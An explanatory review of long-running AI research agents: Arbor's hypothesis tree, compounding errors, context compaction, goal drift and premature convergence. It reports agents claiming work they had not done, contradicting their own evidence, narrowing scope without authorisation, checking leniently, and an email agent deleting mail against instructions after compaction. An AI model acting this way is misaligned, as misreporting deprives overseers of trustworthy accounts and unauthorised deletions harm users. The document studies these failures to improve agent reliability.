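The root of the tree is the program that Arbor has to improve. Below it are broad directions, and below those are specific changes to test. Each node has three parts:

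```
node            = (hypothesis, insight, metadata)

insight(leaf)   = the lesson from its own experiment
insight(parent) = a summary of the insights of its children
```

The hypothesis is a testable claim about how to improve the program, and it never changes once written. The metadata include the node's status, its score, a factual description of the result and a link to the exact version of the code that produced it. Keeping the factual description separate from the insight, which interprets the result, lets a later reader reject the interpretation without losing the facts.

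A long-running agent called the coordinator manages the tree but has no tools for editing code. It gives each experiment to a short-lived agent called an executor, which can edit code but not the tree. One cycle has six steps:

1. Observe. The coordinator reads the untested hypotheses, the recent results, the insights so far and the current best version of the program.
2. Ideate. It chooses a node and adds a few hypotheses below it. Each must state a mechanism, an observable sign of success and any conflicts with earlier findings. Lessons from abandoned branches serve as constraints, so that the coordinator does not propose the same failure again.
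3. Select. It decides which hypotheses to test. It may choose one that looks likely to raise the score, or one whose failure would clear up an important uncertainty.
4. Dispatch. Each executor receives one hypothesis and a fresh copy of the best program. It makes the change and measures the score on the development data, which the agents may use as often as they like.
5. Backpropagate. The coordinator adds the score, result and insight to the node. A language model then rewrites the insight of every node above it, up to the root, in fewer than 200 words each.
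6. Decide. The coordinator extends a branch, abandons it, stops the run or tries to merge a change into the best version, which requires a better score on a held-out test.

In the notation used earlier, the first three steps are Choose, the fourth is Run and the last two are Update. The tree is S_t, and the scaffold saves it to disk after every change. When the coordinator's history fills 80% of its 200,000-token context window, the scaffold compacts all but the 20 most recent turns. Since the next cycle begins by reading the tree again, the coordinator loses only ideas it never recorded there.

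Insights from different branches are combined only at a common ancestor, in one short summary. This keeps the record readable, but details that matter to other branches may be lost as insights move up the tree. Jin and colleagues did not measure how often the insights are correct.

### Why executors may not change their hypothesis

An executor may fix bugs, choose settings and rerun its experiment, but it must not change the hypothesis. Suppose it is testing whether stricter checking of answers makes a search agent more accurate. Accuracy does not improve, so the executor also lets the agent search for longer, and accuracy rises. If it reports this score, the tree will record the gain from longer searches as a gain from stricter checking. The next summary will repeat the error one level up, and the coordinator may spend several cycles refining an idea that did not work.

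In Arbor, a failed hypothesis is useful as long as the failure is attributed to the right node. A coding agent trying to raise a score would normally be right to switch to a better idea, but Arbor instructs its executor that if an idea underperforms after an honest attempt, "that is the finding to report". The executor must also check that the new code ran.

The tools enforce some of this separation. An executor cannot edit the tree, and the coordinator cannot make even a small improvement without creating a node for it. But the rule against changing the hypothesis is only an instruction, so an executor could test something else under the original name. Since the executor writes its own report, the error might go unnoticed until someone inspected the code.

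### From stricter checking to wider evidence

Jin and colleagues describe one run in which the hypotheses changed substantially. Arbor had to improve the scaffold of an agent that answers BrowseComp questions. The original agent attempted each question once, using tools to search the web and read pages.

The first hypothesis was that the agent gave near-miss answers, which matched the obvious clues in a question but not the finer details. Executors tried two remedies, checking an answer against each condition separately and looking for evidence that contradicted the answer. Both improved accuracy on the development questions, so stricter checking seemed the right direction.

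Further experiments showed that a checker could reject a wrong answer but could rarely recover the right one if the search had not already found it. Part of the gain from looking for contradictions also came from tidying up the wording of answers, not from better evidence. The coordinator therefore aimed to gather wider evidence instead of checking answers more strictly.

The new design ran several independent searches for each question. It kept the candidate answers and supporting evidence from all of them, then chose the answer whose evidence covered the most conditions. A majority vote would have missed correct answers that only one or two searches had found.

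Later experiments showed the limits of this idea. Giving each search a different persona only reordered candidates from the same pool. Letting the final judge search the web worked on the development questions but did not generalise. Searches became less independent when they all shared one way of breaking down the question, so the final lesson was to share evidence between searches but not plans.

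Arbor changed its hypothesis in this run after finding that the right answer was often missing from the candidates, which explained why the checkers had stopped helping and pointed to a different kind of solution. It tested 26 nodes, of which ten improved the development score and three became part of the best version. However, this account is the developers' own reading of one successful run, and an agent with an ordinary log might have made the same discovery.

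### Results on six tasks

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on six tasks, giving each system 48 hours per task. Codex used GPT-5.5. Arbor and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison between those two is the most informative about the scaffold. The table gives scores on the held-out tests.

| Task | Start | Codex | Claude Code | Arbor |
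|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps needed to reach a target (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Prediction error of a small language model (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved at a command line | 69.8% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| BrowseComp, questions answered correctly | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
| Search questions of suitable difficulty | 5.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
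| Mathematics problems of suitable difficulty | 1.0% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 20.8% |

(In the last two tasks, the agents improve a program that writes questions. A question counts if a strong model gets it wrong at first but right within four attempts.)

Arbor came first on all six tasks, but by very different margins. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 41 of 53 tasks and Codex solved 39. On Karpathy's *autoresearch* task, it was barely ahead of Claude Code. Its leads were clearest on BrowseComp and the mathematics problems. The held-out gate used the test scores to choose between versions, which may have inflated Arbor's results somewhat.

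Arbor's lead does not seem to come from using many more tokens, since it used 20 to 43 million per task, a similar amount to its rivals. The improved BrowseComp agent does use more computation on each question than the original, because it makes several searches instead of one. But its gains were evidently not specific to BrowseComp, since they carried over to two benchmarks that Arbor had not used. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and from 61% to 69% on DeepSearchQA, which also tests web research.

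### What the tree and the insights contribute

Jin and colleagues tested whether two parts of Arbor matter by removing each one separately and running the resulting versions on MLE-Bench Lite. One version attached every experiment directly to the root, which turned the tree into a flat list. The other kept the tree but did not pass insights upwards.

| Version | Tasks with a medal | Count out of 22 |
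|---|---|---|
| Full Arbor | 81.82% | 18 |
| Without the tree | 63.64% | 14 |
| Without insight feedback | 54.54% | 12 |

All three versions submitted valid solutions to every task, so crashes do not explain the gaps. But the gaps are only four and six tasks, and probably come from a single run of each version. Jin and colleagues say they ran each method three times unless otherwise specified, and don't give the number of runs for this experiment. With three runs there would be 66 attempts per version, and most averages would not correspond to a whole number of tasks. Here every figure does, including the separate counts of gold, silver and bronze medals. By contrast, the Codex bronze rate of 1.52% on the same benchmark is one medal in 66 attempts, which is consistent with three runs.

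Suppose full Arbor won a medal on every task where the flat version did, and on four more. If the two versions were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same version one time in eight. For the six tasks lost without insight feedback, the figure is about one in 32. Both figures assume the most favourable case, because any task that went the other way would weaken the evidence.

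Passing insights upwards therefore quite likely helps, and the tree plausibly does too. Jin and colleagues also argue that a tree without insights is worse than no tree at all, but this rests on a difference of two tasks. The experiment is still valuable because it comes close to comparing two forms of storage directly. The flat version is similar to a log of experiments, and it used the same language model and budget as the full system.

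Arbor worked less well when progress required a new way of framing the problem. On the *autoresearch* task, only 15 of the 150 nodes it tested improved the development score. Arbor eventually recorded that adjusting one setting at a time had stopped helping and that the algorithm needed a larger change. But the tree could not provide that change, and Jin and colleagues write that finding it "still depended on prior judgment". New hypotheses in Arbor begin as refinements, alternatives or corrections of what is already in the tree, so it is good at narrowing down an idea but less likely to produce one with little connection to the rest.

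## How errors and changes of aim accumulate across cycles

Each cycle starts from what earlier cycles recorded, so a research loop carries forward mistakes as well as findings. A false result may enter the research state and mislead later work. Compaction may remove an instruction or caveat that the agent still needs. The agent may also drift from the user's question to a different one. All three problems can occur in a single run, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

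### False findings that later work relies on

Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of adding an error that nobody catches. Write q for this chance and t for the number of cycles:

```
P(at least one error in t cycles)  =  1 − (1 − q)^t

q = 0.05, t = 20:   1 − 0.95^20  =  1 − 0.36  =  64%
```

If each cycle has an independent 5% chance of introducing an error, and errors are never corrected, the chance that a run contains at least one error passes 50% in the 14th cycle. With an error rate of 1%, this would take 69 cycles, so a modest gain in reliability allows a much longer run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes the same point about the steps of a single task.

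The 5% is only an illustration, and it may be too low. Kosmos adds up to ten results per cycle, and experts judged about one in seven of the data-analysis statements in its reports to be wrong. False results can come from bugs, or from small experiments whose findings reverse at a larger scale. They do the most harm when they come early, because an error in cycle 2 of a 20-cycle run can affect the 18 cycles that follow.

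*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that survived repeated checks. An agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions, each at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included only one setting for each family. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every run had finished, but the checker took its list of runs from the launcher rather than the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never started four of the planned runs. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. More reviews of the same kind would not have helped, because the checker's list omitted the same runs as the launcher.

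### Errors that make further errors more likely

Errors may not be independent either. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. A model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn it gets one of the words and must add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Even models with over 200 billion parameters did this, although they performed well when a long history contained no errors. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. It may occur because language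 models produce likely continuations of their input, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning without referring to earlier answers works for a running total, but a research agent has to consult its earlier results.

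In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and found that reasoning models are still vulnerable. They gave each model one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told it to verify them before writing its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 difficult problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
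|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost only a few points, and GPT-5 did about as well with a wrong draft as without one on another competition's problems. GPT-OSS-20B was so sensitive to wrong drafts that its accuracy fell when it repeatedly revised its own solutions.

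Even when told that a draft was wrong, the models did worse on most benchmarks than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, because they could measure how similar two solutions were. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch, so a model can evidently reject an answer and still follow much of the reasoning behind it.

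*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and reports that over 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. But each question has only three wrong options, so after several earlier mistakes a new one would often match by chance. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

Newer models still have this weakness, but the stronger ones have less of it. The newest models Cheng and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

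The evidence from agents performing tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures on three benchmarks and estimated that agents kept repeating or building on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on questions that require tools, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These estimates rest on manual judgements, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find another approach.

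### What compaction drops

An agent can also go wrong because its record is missing something. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent disobeyed in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much, but not all, of the misbehaviour.

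In a larger test, which included long web-research sessions, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. In one set of histories, they kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fewer as the histories grew longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) adds that summaries of longer histories vary more in length and content, which makes the losses harder to predict.

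The 17% may exaggerate the problem for current research agents. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small, and the researchers had built many of the histories by joining unrelated conversations, where an old instruction could reasonably look out of date. But they also tested 126 instructions that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied complete runs by stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one task, agents had to recreate a program from its behaviour under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. After the first compaction, the summary left out about one rule on average, and after ten it left out about two.

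There was little sign of this in the agents' scores. The two models with million-token context windows performed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agents' ability to recover their progress by rereading their code on disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

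Neither study counted how often negative results and caveats survive, which matters more for research. Like the lost rules, these can disappear without disrupting the work, and few of the *AREX* summaries mentioned doubts about the evidence.

Repeated rewriting can destroy a record more abruptly. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang and colleagues described what they called context collapse. Their agent kept notes on how to do tasks in simulated apps, and a language model rewrote all the notes at each step. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. This is one example and doesn't show how common such collapses are. To prevent them, the researchers had the system add and edit small entries instead of ever rewriting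 the whole set at once.

### When the question itself changes

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. They measured it with real language models in a simulated stock market. In one version, the agent's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of its investments, but it had to pursue profit for a while first and then return to the main goal. They compared the share of the budget that went to low-emission stocks with the share in a baseline run that had no such detour:

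```
drift  =  share in the baseline run − share in the test run     (0 if negative)
```

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift score is 0.2. A separate score measures whether it fails to sell the stocks it bought to make a profit.

The agents drifted more after longer detours. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy new ones. If research agents behave the same way, they may continue an earlier side investigation even when they state the original question correctly.

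To find the cause, the researchers replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly low, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they instead filled the history with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever they have been doing, much as in self-conditioning. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also advise against using the test to compare future models, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

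In the stock market, any departure from the goal counts as drift. In research, changing the question is sometimes the right response to a finding. The position paper by Wang and colleagues on agents and control theory therefore separates a reformulation that evidence requires from one that merely fits the direction the search has taken. It proposes that the agent maintain a "research goal state":

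```
RGS_t = (Q, H_t, E+_t, E−_t, E?_t, G_t)

Q             the original question
H_t           the current hypotheses
E+, E−, E?    supporting, contradicting and unresolved evidence
G_t           the hypotheses the agent regards as established
```

The agent rereads this record every few steps. A program compares each new search or experiment with Q and flags any whose similarity falls below a threshold. If the agent does not return to Q after several cycles in a row of rereading the record, it must either justify a new question from the evidence or keep the old one. A new question needs explicit confirmation.

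Comparing each task with the original question makes sense because research can drift in small steps, each close to the last. But similarity measures relevance only crudely. Kosmos's tests of flippase genes were a reasonable part of its study of vulnerable neurons, although their wording may have little in common with the objective. An irrelevant task can also use many of the same words as the question. Wang and colleagues did not test the proposal, so there is no evidence yet on how many false alarms it would raise.

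A more direct check would be to ask which recorded result made the old question unsuitable, and whether the agent would have kept that question if the result had been different. Arbor's change from stricter checking to wider evidence passes this test, because its experiments had shown that the correct answer was often missing from the candidates. An agent would fail the test if it changed its question only because the last twenty papers it read were about a neighbouring topic. Kosmos's report after 35 cycles was less cohesive than its report after cycle 8, which may reflect drift, but the researchers judged the reports' cohesion and not their closeness to the objective.

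Some published figures on drift come from simulations rather than real agents. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports that in a simulation of 847 workflows, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% when systems drifted, and three combined repairs reduced drift by 81.5%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents drift or whether the repairs would work. Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, argue that dividing research among agents with small, separate contexts should reduce drift. They ran real agents, which solved 43.1% of tasks on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but that score doesn't measure drift.

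### Agents on open scientific problems

*Into the Unknown* comes closest to observing these failures in real research. Ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted each project with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it in the same workspace, up to five times, unless it judged its work complete.

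None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

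A single failed item was enough to fail the whole check. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the individual integrity items. It also graded all the submissions, including its own, which may have worked in its favour.

To find out why the submissions failed, Lee and colleagues inspected the full records of 64 submissions, drawn from a set of 105.

| Behaviour | What the agent did | Submissions (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
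| Lenient self-checking | Treated a limited check as proof of a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence | 58 (91%) |
| Insufficient backtracking | Noticed an unmet requirement but reported it or worked around it, and did not try to fix it | 34 (53%) |
| Unauthorised narrowing of scope | Replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim | 21 (33%) |

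(The paper says that the sample spans all nine agents, but 105 submissions correspond to seven agents with 15 projects each. The inspection may therefore predate the addition of the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.)

Lenient checks let false findings remain in the record, and narrowing the scope changes the aim without a finding to justify it. Insufficient backtracking is harder to classify. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when the agent held back a fifth of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed a target for data efficiency and did worse on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around these results and reported them honestly. Lee and colleagues object only that it stopped while the objectives were still unmet.

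As in Corral, each percentage is the share of runs in which a behaviour occurred at least once, so longer runs tend to raise it. The inspection also can't establish that these behaviours caused the failures, because there were no fully successful submissions to compare with. For a given agent, longer runs were no more likely than shorter ones to satisfy the conditions, but harder projects may have taken longer, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

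### Tracing and withdrawing a false claim

Provenance links let a reader or a program trace a claim to its source. *Into the Unknown* instructed its agents that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry, yet 85 submissions contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. Instructions are evidently not enough, and a program has to check the numbers, as a script did for the sea-temperature paper.

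Finding a false claim is only the start, because other claims may depend on it. Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with the truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief. Suppose a yeast laboratory's record contains these entries:

```
A   strain 12 lacks gene X                  source: strain list
B   strain 12 grows poorly                  source: growth curve
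C   gene X codes for the missing enzyme     because of A and B
D   blocking gene X should slow growth      because of C
```

If someone finds that strain 12 is mislabeled in the strain list, the program withdraws A. C's only justification relied on A, so the program withdraws C and then D. B remains, because the growth curve is still a valid measurement of whatever strain was in the dish. If a separate experiment also supported C, C and D would stay. A justification in Doyle's system can also depend on the absence of a belief. For example, the laboratory might trust a growth curve as long as there is no sign of contamination. If contamination were later reported, the program would withdraw everything that depended on that curve.

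Research agents already store some of the links that automatic withdrawal requires. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol records each hypothesis's parents and evidence. EpiCompass gets part of the same benefit by retesting all its hypotheses on all its experiments, so a deleted experiment would no longer count in the next table. But none of the tests described so far measures how much automatic withdrawal improves an agent's research.

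It would still miss some of the damage, because it can follow only recorded dependencies. For example, a false finding may have led the agent to abandon a promising idea, which leaves no claim to withdraw.

The results on wrong drafts also suggest that marking a claim as retracted is not enough if the model still reads it. Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite or filter the wrong drafts, and separately trained models to start over after judging a draft incorrect. Both approaches helped, but neither fully restored performance. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, which suits a running total but not an investigation that depends on older results. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full history on disk for auditors and give the agent only a short note on what failed and why.

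### Rereading the question and the rules

The simplest way to protect the original instructions from compaction is to keep them out of the summary and add them back unchanged. *RECAP* (2026) describes a method for training agents on long tasks that adds the task prompt back unchanged after every compaction. This protects instructions the user gave at the start, but not those that came later.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a separate tool that extracts the user's constraints from the whole history and attaches them to the summary. It kept over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. Models then complied in 93% to 96% of cases. The retention figure is more informative, because the researchers used two-option questions to measure compliance, and a model can often answer those correctly by chance. This approach could also preserve caveats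 and negative results, but no one has shown this yet.

Rereading the instructions works less well when an agent tends to continue what it was already doing. Arike and colleagues found that telling the agent more forcefully that it had only one goal greatly reduced drift when emails and news articles pushed it towards another. Most agents still drifted in the tests with a detour, which used the same wording. The email agent also disobeyed in 13 of 100 sessions just after receiving the instruction again.

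### Independent rechecks and outside steering

A check is more useful if it doesn't rely on the history that produced the error. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every turn, with mixed results. The extra text filled the context window sooner, and some models made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a fresh start. It took reasoning that models had produced with a long added text in their context and appended an instruction to check everything again. Models reviewed the same reasoning for longer, and reached better answers, when the added text was removed. This supports giving a recheck to a new session that sees only the claim, the data and the original question. The list of things to check must also come from the original plan, as Claude Fable 5's faulty checker shows.

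Verifiers make mistakes too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an untrained verifier to a search agent lowered its average score by about one point. In an example from the same paper, a verifier on a team of agents repeatedly rejected answers that were already good enough and sent the other agents back to work.

Their alternative is an outside agent that steers the working agent during the run. After each step, the outside agent reads the goal and the history and quickly estimates how much an intervention could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons longer and writes advice for the working agent. In one example of the drift this is meant to prevent, the working agent found the actress it needed in its first search, then made three more searches about the same film.

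To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues took intermediate points from earlier runs and continued each one several times, with different advice or none. They rewarded advice that led to better final answers. The table shows the change in the average score on seven question sets, scored from 0 to 100. Without steering, the single agent scored 42.7 and the team of five agents scored 42.5.

| System | When the steering agent intervened | Untrained | Trained |
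|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | About once per task | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Five agents | Target of 25% of turns | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Five agents | At every handoff | −7.1 | +5.3 |

Untrained steering hurt the team, especially when it was frequent, so asking another model to supervise without training it is a poor solution. The steering model was stronger than the single agent it supervised, and some of the gain may come from its better answers rather than from less drift. But when the researchers trained the same model to plan in advance, the gain was only about three points, and when they trained it to verify at the end, the gain was about two, which suggests that intervening during the run matters.

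Shen and colleagues used small models and search questions with known answers. They needed those answers to tell good advice from bad during training. In open research the answers aren't known yet, so a steering agent would have to learn from solved problems, and its judgement might not carry over to unsolved ones.

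## Why loops settle too early on one line of work

Premature convergence occurs when an agent wastes most of its budget refining one idea while better ones go untested. This can happen even if the agent records its results correctly and sticks to the original question. Greedy search makes it more likely because it keeps only changes that help immediately.

### Two changes that work only together

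Suppose an image classifier gets 80% of its test images right, and an agent is considering two changes. One is a higher learning rate, which makes the network adjust itself in larger steps but, on its own, makes training unstable. The other is an extra normalisation step, which steadies training but is a slight handicap at the old learning rate. These invented figures give the accuracy of each combination:

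| | Old learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 80% | 78% |
| With normalisation | 79% | 84% |

A greedy loop that makes one change at a time starts at 80%. It tries the higher learning rate, gets 78% and reverts the change. It then tries normalisation, gets 79% and reverts that too. Together the two changes would give 84%, but each one lowers the score on its own, so the loop never tries them together, however many experiments it runs.

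If the rules allow it, the agent could make both changes in one edit, but it would need a reason to combine two ideas that its log lists as failures. It can't test every pair, because a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, which would take about 17 months at two and a half hours per experiment.

### A ten-week search

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through a greedy search that lasted about ten weeks, tested about 100 hypotheses and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to design a vision transformer, an image-recognition network in which attention normally lets different parts of an image influence one another. The researchers allowed attention only between channels, the features that the network computes from the image. They chose this unfamiliar problem so that the agent could not fall back on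 a standard design.

In each cycle, the agent read its log, proposed changing one variable and submitted one training job. It kept or reverted the change using the same rule as *autoresearch*. People wrote the instructions, decided when to move to a harder dataset and sometimes stepped in, but the agent chose every experiment.

The first dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Safdar and Saadeldin divide the first 42 hypotheses into three regimes:

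| Regime | Hypotheses | Accepted | Average gain when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1–6 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5.71 points |
| Exploitation | 7–13 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0.32 points |
| Saturation | 14–42 | 6 of 29 (21%) | 0.17 points |

The first hypothesis raised accuracy by 21.41 points, which was 79.5% of the agent's total gain on CIFAR-10. It added a feedforward layer, a small network that processes the output of each attention step. Transformers normally have such layers, so the agent was adding a missing standard component more than making a discovery. The other three successes in the discovery regime averaged only 0.48 points, so the decline looks much less steep when the first hypothesis is excluded.

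Once its improvements had leveled off, the agent accepted gains as small as 0.01 percentage points, which is one more image classified correctly if it used the usual 10,000 test images. After the 30th hypothesis, it failed twelve times in a row.

The researchers then made several changes at once. They gave the agent access to published papers and code, let it change the network's code as well as its settings, and told it to cite a source for each hypothesis or say it had none. The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5% (2 of 42) to 76% (16 of 21), and accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. The gains from successful attempts were about as small as before, averaging 0.19 points, but 8 of 21 attempts succeeded, compared with 6 of 29 earlier. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference in success rates.

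Progress slowed again on harder datasets. The agent's hypotheses succeeded 32% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 12% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The agent gained a total of 0.26 points on ImageNet.

### How the agent chose its next experiment

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the agent wrote every hypothesis as an extension of the current best design, a habit that Safdar and Saadeldin call anchoring. It never went back to a design it had discarded, even during long plateaus. This may have been costly. One early CIFAR-100 design reached 84.11%, above the 83.37% of the design that the agent finally settled on, but the full record lists it as discarded and gives no reason. (It may have trained for longer than the others, in which case the scores are not comparable.)

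The agent also became cautious after a bold idea failed. It made several small, safe proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one, and took risks again only when someone prompted it. The paper doesn't count these episodes or define "bold", and one case doesn't fit the pattern. After an ImageNet design lowered accuracy by 14.72 points, the programme's worst result, the agent next proposed another structural change of a similar kind, which became one of only two successes on ImageNet.

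The last part of the ImageNet work is the clearest example of anchoring. The agent had improved its network with a compressed form of attention based on Linformer, a published method. Its next five hypotheses were all variations on that component, and all five failed. During this stretch it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation. It followed its own advice only with its sixth hypothesis, which used a different kind of attention. That failed too, and the researchers ended the programme.

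It tested other design choices more thoroughly. After most successes, it ran an ablation of the new component. It also tried the common practice of splitting attention into several parallel "heads" at two stages, but kept a single head because accuracy fell both times.

### Findings that reverse at a larger scale

A greedy loop treats each verdict as settled, although the verdict holds only for the design and data that the agent tested. When the agent moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, with a network almost four times as large, three training settings reversed their effect:

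| Setting | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which trains on blends of two images | +0.68 points when turned off | +0.77 points when turned on |
| Label smoothing, which discourages complete confidence in an answer | +0.13 points when turned off | +0.30 points when turned on |
| Drop-path, which skips parts of the network at random during training | +0.46 points when turned off | −0.60 points when turned off |

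All three settings make it harder for a network to memorise its training images. A larger network memorises more easily, and CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class, so the reversals make sense. Some of the smaller effects may still be noise, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that differences in the training procedure may also have contributed.

The agent carried its old settings over to the new dataset without checking them. It retested them only because a person told it to retune, and it needed several hypotheses to fix the problems those settings had caused.

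The researchers propose that an agent record the conditions under which it accepted each finding, such as the dataset, network size and length of training. When any of these changes, the loop would automatically retest the most important findings. They have not tried this, but it would take only a few experiments per change of scale. The proposal covers only accepted findings, but rejected ones need the same treatment. In the example at the start of this section, normalisation fails at the old learning rate and succeeds at the higher one.

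### The rule, the model and the history

Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow caused most of the agent's greedy behaviour. The agent proposed far more code changes once the workflow encouraged them, although the model had not changed. It also once planned to return to an earlier design if progress stalled, but the workflow did not support this. They attribute the agent's caution after failed bold attempts, and its preference for familiar, well-cited papers, to the model itself.

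Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because a rule that allows one change at a time and reverts whatever does not help will make the search greedy whatever the agent's tendencies. A single run under a single rule can't show whether the same agent would have explored more widely under another. The rise in code changes is weak evidence, because the researchers began allowing them at the same time as they gave the agent access to papers and new instructions. They acknowledge these limits and present their view of how much is due to the workflow and how much to the model as a hypothesis for others to test.

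*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by running six agents with different workflows on the same model, GPT-5.4. Each agent attempted 18 machine-learning problems three times, with 100 steps per run. A greedy loop modelled on *autoresearch* improved results by an average of 0.192 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure. The best tree search, which can return to earlier versions, improved them by 0.193, and the other four agents did worse than both.

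Concentrating on one line of work can be a good strategy if the line is promising. Greedy search did well on problems where small changes often helped and stalled where they rarely did. An agent that began greedily and broadened its search when progress stalled did better than both leading agents. Zou and colleagues also found that early improvement and steady movement in a few directions predicted an agent's final result, but the variety of solutions it tried did not.

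Agents also get stuck when no rule makes them revert changes. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) let agents edit and submit programs as often as they liked. Eight runs of the same agent on one programming problem levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computing. To find out why, the researchers had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to map them. Most runs stayed within one small region of the map, which the researchers call an "idea basin".

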